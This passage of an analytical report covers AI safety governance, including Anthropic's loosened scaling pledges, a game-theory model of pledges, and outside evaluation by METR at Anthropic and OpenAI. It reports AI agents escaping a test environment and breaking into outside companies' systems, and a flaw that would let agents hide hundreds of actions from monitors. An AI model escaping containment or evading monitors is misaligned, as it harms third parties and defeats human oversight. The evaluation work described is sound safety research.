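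The objection doesn't apply to governance. How a company distributes its models has nothing to do with whether staff can report a danger, who investigates it, or whether the company punishes those who report it. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it hasn't published the policy, which it could do without changing its models. If anything, an open developer needs staff to speak up before a release more than a closed one does, because it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

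Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which the institute also describes as releasing open models, all finished ahead of Mistral under the same rules. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms, the domain that includes the fine-tuning indicator, while Mistral got an F. Z.ai also answered most of the survey.

Mistral has also fallen short of a voluntary commitment, made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that hadn't fulfilled that commitment. On this point, Mistral has less of an excuse than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never made the commitment.

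Going by the published scores, Mistral would still get an F even if the institute answered the objection by removing current harms from the index altogether. On the assumption most favourable to Mistral, that it scored zero in that domain, its average over the other five would rise from 0.33 to about 0.40, while a D- starts at 0.7. The change might move it past DeepSeek, whose average would fall slightly.

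## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a pledge that came to depend on rivals

Mistral broke its commitment by not publishing a safety framework. Anthropic published the industry's first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. By February 2026, it had made that promise depend largely on how it compared with its competitors. The change is easy to trace because Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online and logs each change.

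### The promises of 2023

Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Each level required security measures before training and further measures before release. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

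Anthropic allowed that a model might drop to a lower safety level if the world's defences improved, or if dangerous information became widely available anyway, but it refused to count information available from other companies' language models. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would relax its policy because of a competitor's behaviour only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

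Some of the promises were specific enough that a breach would be clear, such as the promise to test models for dangerous abilities every three months. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the shortcomings it found after the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline encouraged rushed work. That argument is reasonable, and few companies would have reported a three-day delay, but Anthropic still loosened its own commitment after missing it.

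### The dispute over the fourth level

Anthropic had also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that it would know the next set of warning signs before it got near them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the online publication Obsolete, pointed out that the company still hadn't defined ASL-4 as promised.

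Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered detailed tests for the warning signs, which Anthropic hadn't published.

Both were partly right. The version then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the relevant abilities, such as giving substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. But for weapons risks it left the content of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update".

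Anthropic hadn't breached its policy, though, because it had already withdrawn the promise. The changelog in the policy's third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates the withdrawal to March 2025, about two months before the release of Opus 4. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in discrete levels. Anthropic's website summary of the revision mentions the replacement commitment but not the withdrawal, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it.

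The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the company's trust. This procedure determines who can change a promise, but it doesn't stop them from changing it shortly before it is due. A compliance review like the one Homewood and colleagues describe would have compared Anthropic's conduct in May 2025 with its policy of May 2025 and found nothing wrong on this point. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have had to compare the policy with its earlier versions.

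### From a footnote to the main text

By October 2024, Anthropic had expanded the policy's emergency exception into an escape clause that depended on rivals, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the AI governance organisation GovAI. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in such a case.

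The pledge was already conditional, but the condition was in a footnote, and many people took the pledge to be binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

In version 3.0, Anthropic put the condition in the main text. It separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic itself committed to keep its existing ASL-3 protections and to publish Risk Reports, which are periodic written assessments of the risks from its models and practices. It dropped its commitment to stronger protections against theft of its models by hostile states and instead recommended them to the industry.

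Under an appendix to its new policy, Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

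Neither commitment to delay applies when the race is close and even one serious competitor is careless. This is the case that worries people most, and the one in which the pressure to cut corners is greatest. "Highly capable" is also a demanding condition. In February 2026 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

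The new pledge is also harder to check. To test the 2023 pledge, a reviewer needed Anthropic's test results and evidence of its safeguards, all of which Anthropic held. Testing the new one also requires knowing how close competitors' unreleased models are to Anthropic's and how well those competitors control them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and will have to use its judgement. A reviewer could read the internal memo in which managers decided that Anthropic had no significant lead, but would struggle to show that the managers were wrong.

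After questions from readers, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This wording is closer to the "may consider" that Stelling and colleagues marked down than to a promise that it "will" pause.

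### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to the world depends on every leading developer. If one company paused while the rest carried on, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

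In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also said its danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company with evidence this ambiguous can take precautions itself, as Anthropic did, but it has a weak case for asking everyone else to stop.

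Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which called its own top standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Williams and Freund also describe how a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would require it to pause or pay for costly safeguards.

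Anthropic says it built better filters against weapons-related requests to meet the old policy's ASL-3 standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

### What the critics answer

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, with reservations. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the pledge and really pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because it is honest. But Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and let an outside body decide whether competitors' conduct justified an exception. Such a body would have been hard to set up and would have faced the same shortage of information about competitors, but Anthropic would not have been judging its own reason for an exception.

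They argue that a company that stops selling its best product shows, by giving up revenue, that it believes its own warnings, and governments might act on that. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it found the risk unacceptable but justified the release anyway. They also argue that a company which thinks only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he had done so in June 2026, when he called for the government to have the power to block model releases.

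In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included version 3.0 of the policy in a list of Anthropic's recent failings. In a reply that the blogger thezvi reproduced, Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, for example, but withheld them from general release until June, while selected partners used them to strengthen their defences against cyberattack. He thought the delay had probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

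That is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for safety. But it was ahead at the time, so the episode doesn't show what it would do if it were behind.

Much of the disagreement is about how much influence a company loses when it falls behind. Amodei wants to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a responsible company's practices, and he says this works far better when that company is at the frontier. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei also admits a company can set an example from second place. If its example is nearly as effective from there, a company that pauses loses much less influence than Anthropic fears, and the case for version 3.0 is weaker.

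### When every company has an escape clause

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the AI Safety Index's reviewers accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or eliminating commitments to pause. This doesn't mean all four let themselves relax safeguards when a rival does. OpenAI probably reserved that right in its 2025 framework, but anyone relying on this should check the framework's wording.

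Such a clause might require a company to announce that it is using the clause, show an outsider its evidence about the rival, or keep some safeguards whatever happens. Anthropic's 2025 clause applied when a rival was merely "on track" to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If two companies had clauses like that without such requirements, each could relax its safeguards because it expected the other to.

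### A game with two firms

A simple game shows why this is tempting. Two firms have each pledged to hold back models they can't make safe. The numbers below are invented and stand for how well each firm does, counting everything it cares about.

| | Firm B keeps the pledge | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps the pledge | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A drops it | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

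If B keeps its pledge, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its pledge, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. A gains 1 by dropping in either case, and the same is true for B. So both firms drop their pledges and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither firm is malicious or mistaken about the risk.

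Now suppose that someone catches a firm that drops its pledge with probability *p*, and that being caught costs the firm a penalty *F*. Dropping still gains 1 but costs *pF* on average, so a firm that goes by averages will keep its pledge only if

*pF* > 1

The chance of detection has to be above 25 per cent with a penalty of 4, and above 50 per cent with a penalty of 2. If the penalty is less than 1, even certain detection isn't enough.

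Verification without a penalty therefore does not deter a firm from dropping its pledge. Even if an embedded evaluator caught every breach, making *p* equal to 1, with no penalty *F* would be zero and the firm would still gain 1 by dropping the pledge. Version 3.0 is close to this case. Anthropic announced the change itself, so nobody had to detect it, and no regulator or contract penalized the company.

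A penalty also fails without verification. If the penalty is 100 but the chance of detection is 1 in 200, the average penalty per violation is only 0.5. Responsible Care had a version of this problem in its early years, whereas the Gujarat experiment combined repeat measurements with a regulator that could punish the factories.

The reviewer also has to be accurate. Suppose the reviewer wrongly condemns a firm that has kept its pledge with probability *q*. Keeping the pledge then costs *qF* on average, and the condition becomes

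(*p* − *q*)*F* > 1

A reviewer who catches half of all breaches but also wrongly accuses 30 per cent of honest firms gives (0.5 − 0.3) × 4 = 0.8 when the penalty is 4, which is too little. Without the false accusations, the result would be 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than enough. False accusations are a problem for reviews of AI safety, where Anthropic itself often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a bigger problem for judgements of safety culture.

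Some broken promises will also be easier to detect than others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public, but outsiders can't easily see whether it has kept training one or is using one internally. A pledge about training or internal use therefore needs either closer inspection or a much larger penalty.

### What the game leaves out

AI companies watch each other for years, so suppose the firms play this game repeatedly instead of once, and that if one drops its pledge, the other notices and both go without pledges from then on. The firm that drops its pledge still gains 1 in that round, but it loses 1 in every later round, because each firm then gets 2 instead of 3. If a firm gives each round a fraction *d* of the weight it gives the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain of 1 when *d* is above one half. Two firms this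 patient can keep their pledges without anyone to fine them, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

The best defence of making a pledge depend on rivals is that a firm has less to gain by cheating if it expects its competitor to respond in kind. But it matters where the firms start. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and would lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under version 3.0, they note, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. In the game, two firms that copy each other get 3 each in every round if they begin by keeping their pledges, but stay at 2 if both wait for the other to go first.

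Companies may also become less patient as AI advances. The Obsolete article cites a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who said in February 2024 that voluntary governance works only for a time, and that competitive pressure takes over near human-level AI. A firm that expects the next model to settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds of competition.

Damage to its reputation can penalize a firm even when no authority does. If a firm would lose more than 1 in trust by breaking its pledge, it will keep the pledge. Anthropic lost some trust over Version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund, but it still came first in the AI Safety Index a few months later. Readers who compare companies may forgive a broken promise if the other companies look worse.

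Staff can also change a company's incentives. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. This is a chief executive's account of his own recruiting, but it is plausible in an industry where a few researchers are very valuable.

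Customers may give a firm reason to keep its pledge or to drop it. Some will pay for a supplier they trust. But Amodei complains that competitors sell against Anthropic by advertising looser limits on biology, because Anthropic's filters against bioweapons also block legitimate research. For customers who want looser limits, a firm that relaxes its safeguards has a better product, so the firm's gain from dropping the pledge would be more than 1.

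Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The simple game doesn't predict this. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, the six-week delay runs until January, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pause. Anthropic had recently gone public, so it now also answers to public shareholders.

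A six-week delay may hurt Anthropic less than the game assumes, and the goodwill may be worth more. Either way, the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay behind the announcement, that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

Outsiders can check part of this, since they will notice if Anthropic puts a new advanced model on general release before January. They will also be able to check a related promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027, for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

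## Anthropic and METR: from reviewing a report to working inside the company

Anthropic loosened its pledges in version 3.0 of its policy but promised more openness. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the threats it worries about, its evidence, its safeguards and its past decisions. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic would only "work towards a practice of" getting outsiders to review the reports comprehensively and in public.

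Most of the outside review so far has come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In October 2025, METR began assessing Anthropic's risk reports. A year later, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space and nearly the same access as its own employees. The second arrangement is much more useful for judging safety culture, because a reviewer who starts from the company's report mostly learns about what the company chose to include.

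### What Anthropic disclosed in August

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three threats the report covers: misalignment in high-stakes settings (models acting against their developers' intentions where that could do great damage), AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic raised its rating of the first risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that it had a model it did not plan to release, and that its bioweapon filters, introduced in May 2025, were off in 133 million contractor chats until April 2026.

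In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admitted that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, since Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to. But he said the report improved his opinion of Anthropic only if the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst, which readers can't check from the report.

The gap in the filters also raises questions about culture. Did anyone at Anthropic notice it before April, and did they tell a manager? If so, who decided that it could wait? To find out, a reviewer would need to read internal messages and interview the people involved.

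### Reviews of the written reports

In October 2025, METR published its first review (METR, 2025). It covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model secretly works against the people who use it. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on evidence the public couldn't see.

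Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report on 3 March 2026, and METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* nine days later. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. It also discussed the redactions in the public version, which it could do only because it had seen the full text.

METR (2026) was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the section of the February Risk Report on automated AI research and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also said Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before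 automating it fully.

A survey of safety culture can have all the same faults, and a reviewer working from documents can find them. But the reviewer still has to accept the company's decisions about what to leave out. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had also relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

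On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of the August report's section on misalignment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, says in a heading that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Both can be true, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But a reader who accepts METR's doubts about the method has to rely on METR's judgement, rather than Anthropic's reasoning, for the low-risk rating.

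METR reviewed the section on automated research in November, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the chapter on weapons. All three main threats in the August report therefore got an outside reviewer. Safety culture is not one of those threats, so readers could learn very little about it from even an excellent review of every chapter.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

METR had already done some work on Anthropic's internal systems. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In September, after Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems, Anthropic asked METR to investigate four incidents over eight weeks.

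The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is broader. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

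METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Because practices are included, METR can write about how people at Anthropic make decisions as well as what the models can do. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

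| Tier | What evaluators can see | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | None |
| Third | Nearly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

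Anthropic can veto publication of a first-tier evaluator's report. A favourable report from such an evaluator is weaker evidence than the same report from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. That would let both sides build trust gradually, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable in its first review.

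A study of culture seldom needs customer data or details of a model's architecture, but legal privilege is more of a problem. Companies often have lawyers investigate complaints of retaliation, and the lawyers' files may be privileged. METR might learn that an employee complained and how the complaint ended, but not what the investigators found.

### The argument over who controls the text

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express, also describes the negotiations behind such arrangements. In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.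 One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

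The sources were anonymous, so the exact demands are uncertain. But Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, a clause like that can let it block publication of nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company, because nearly all of it is confidential until someone publishes it.

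The companies' fears about trade secrets are reasonable. An evaluator who works at one developer this year could work at a rival next year. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that they had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and later probed its computer systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators as they work, to prevent leaks. That could be tolerable while an evaluator tests a model, but it would be especially damaging to research on culture, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager with a colleague in the room.

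Another measure would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Less would be lost this way, since evaluators at different companies could still ask the same questions and compare the answers they're allowed to publish. But they would lose the ability to compare companies firsthand, as a visiting nuclear engineer can compare plants after seeing several in person.

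### Why the interviews need to be private

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for developers that give evaluators inside access. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter with similar demands, such as protection from retaliation.

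The private interviews matter most for judging culture. A report that the company delays for three months may be out of date, but it can still describe what staff told the evaluators. If staff never felt safe enough to speak, though, the evaluators have nothing to publish on that subject, even if they are free to publish whatever they find.

Access to internal systems can't fully replace interviews. If an evaluator reads every message about a model's release and finds no objections, that is as hard to interpret as an empty register of concerns.

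Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR, which will help but doesn't guarantee anonymity. In a small team, readers could recognize who made a published remark even without a name. An evaluator can reduce this risk by combining several people's accounts and publishing only what more than one person reported. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how OpenAI later set tighter limits on what one evaluator may publish from talking to its employees.

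It also matters whom METR interviews. The blogger thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Anthropic's technical staff tend to show a greater sense of responsibility than people at other AI companies. But some of his conversations suggest that much of the company doesn't share this culture and expects to muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. These are one man's impressions, and he doesn't say how many people he spoke to. If they are right, METR may get too flattering a picture by judging Anthropic by its risk assessment teams. METR's access is modelled on theirs, and they are the colleagues it will probably meet most often. It should also talk to people in sales, product and infrastructure, and to people who have left.

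### What a heavily redacted report looks like

METR published a large study of Anthropic on 5 November, which shows that redactions can affect a report even when the company does not change its conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

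METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

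METR also cited informal polls and interviews in which users of Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The caution METR had urged in May about Anthropic's own survey applies here too, because people find it hard to estimate how long their work would have taken without help.

Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as writing that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. One redacted part, which a worried reader would especially want to see, analysed the bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

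*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published on uncutnews.ch, includes a German translation of METR's full statement on the redactions. The site is not reliable enough to use alone, but the text fits the other accounts. According to the translation, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered. METR added a table of the key evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

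McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was writing about. Those are good reasons to hide a training method but poor ones to hide a finding about culture, which would seldom help a competitor build a better model. Readers should therefore be more suspicious of long redactions in any chapter on culture the embedded team publishes than of similar gaps in a chapter on training.

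METR's right to dispute a redaction helps readers, but it doesn't settle the dispute. METR might say that a missing paragraph contains evidence of a serious failing, and Anthropic might reply that it contains a trade secret. Readers would know that the two disagree, but not who is right. Someone both sides trust would have to read the paragraph and decide, and the tiers don't provide for such a person.

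### Can a guest be a critic?

Anthropic chose METR itself, and experts told Reuters that being chosen by the company under review weakens an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's criteria address part of the problem. For example, evaluators should not own shares in the company or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR is funded by donations and had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free tokens (credit for using them). The arrangement therefore differs from the model that failed in Gujarat, where auditors were paid by those they audited.

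Anthropic's power over METR comes from access instead. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost". METR has supplied evidence for her view. After it investigated an incident at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, the two organisations said they had worried that their report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings but admitted that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

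Some critics also point to personal ties. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan opinion piece that draws on the New York Post, notes that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate and colleague at OpenAI. It also suggests a risk of fraud and corruption but gives no evidence for this. The concern about personal ties is fair, because people who share friends and assumptions can miss the same things, as the nuclear engineers did before Davis-Besse.

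METR's record suggests that it will criticise Anthropic anyway. It rejected part of the company's reasoning in May. In November it reported that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. METR's Ajeya Cotra then said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. But these disputes were about evidence and forecasts, and it may be harder for six people to report that the colleagues they work beside are afraid of their boss.

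The other common complaint is that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, which would leave some things unreviewed. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank inspectors also work for a regulator, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Krell would still rather have METR inside Anthropic than not, and wants the company to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

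Others in the same article were more enthusiastic. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it "the best news I've seen all week". Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compared it to letting reviewers see how someone reached the answers instead of only checking the homework.

Six people can do a lot if they stay. An INPO team used to spend about 80 person-weeks on a plant every two years, not counting time spent on the report. Six full-time evaluators pass that total in 14 weeks. But nuclear inspectors worked with familiar reactor designs and an agreed standard, while METR has to work out what to look for as it goes.

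A small team can detect a widespread problem more easily than a local one. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a company has 3,000 staff and six evaluators each interview two people a week. In three months they can interview about 150 people, chosen at random. If managers have pressed 5 per cent of staff to keep quiet about risks, the chance that the evaluators meet none of them is less than one in a thousand. But if the problem is confined to one team of 20, the chance of missing that team is about 36 per cent. So evaluators should interview everyone closest to release decisions and choose only the rest at random. The calculation also assumes that people answer honestly, which again depends on privacy.

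METR has promised to openly describe the scope, access and other limits of its work. Readers can check that description for how many staff METR interviewed, which departments they came from, and whether anyone from Anthropic was present. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report from the embedded team and none on the four break-ins. The list is incomplete, since it omits METR's August report on the OpenAI incident. The team had been in place for less than six weeks, so a short wait is not suspicious.

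## OpenAI: limited access for assessors, and what staff say

METR worked inside OpenAI before it moved a team into Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitors its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other assessors, on narrower terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Between those two months, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and another safety employee left and published an essay criticising the company's culture. Outsiders therefore have assessors' reports, which OpenAI can redact, and former employees' accounts, which nobody independent has checked.

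### The summer pilot

The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to a Reuters story on CNA, the two researchers could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

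METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word that it followed up on the findings, which is the step where the US aviation regulator's assessments stalled.

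UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, which relays a CNBC report, says the reviewers meant the pilot to show what deep access for outsiders could look like, not to give the public a full view of the monitoring system. OpenAI says the findings helped it strengthen its safeguards, so the pilot was probably worth doing. But the reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. By the time they published, their findings described a version of the system that was at least three months old.

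METR got better publication terms for a shorter investigation that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, compared with the three weeks the pilot's researchers had. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers therefore know roughly how much the redactions matter, which they can't learn from the pilot's summary.

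Six days was very little time, though. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first allowed only two days and later invited the investigators back twice. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Four assessors, four sets of terms

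On 16 November OpenAI named four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The first assessments cover whether models act as their developers intend, and whether OpenAI's safeguards work while it trains models and uses them internally.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
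|---|---|---|
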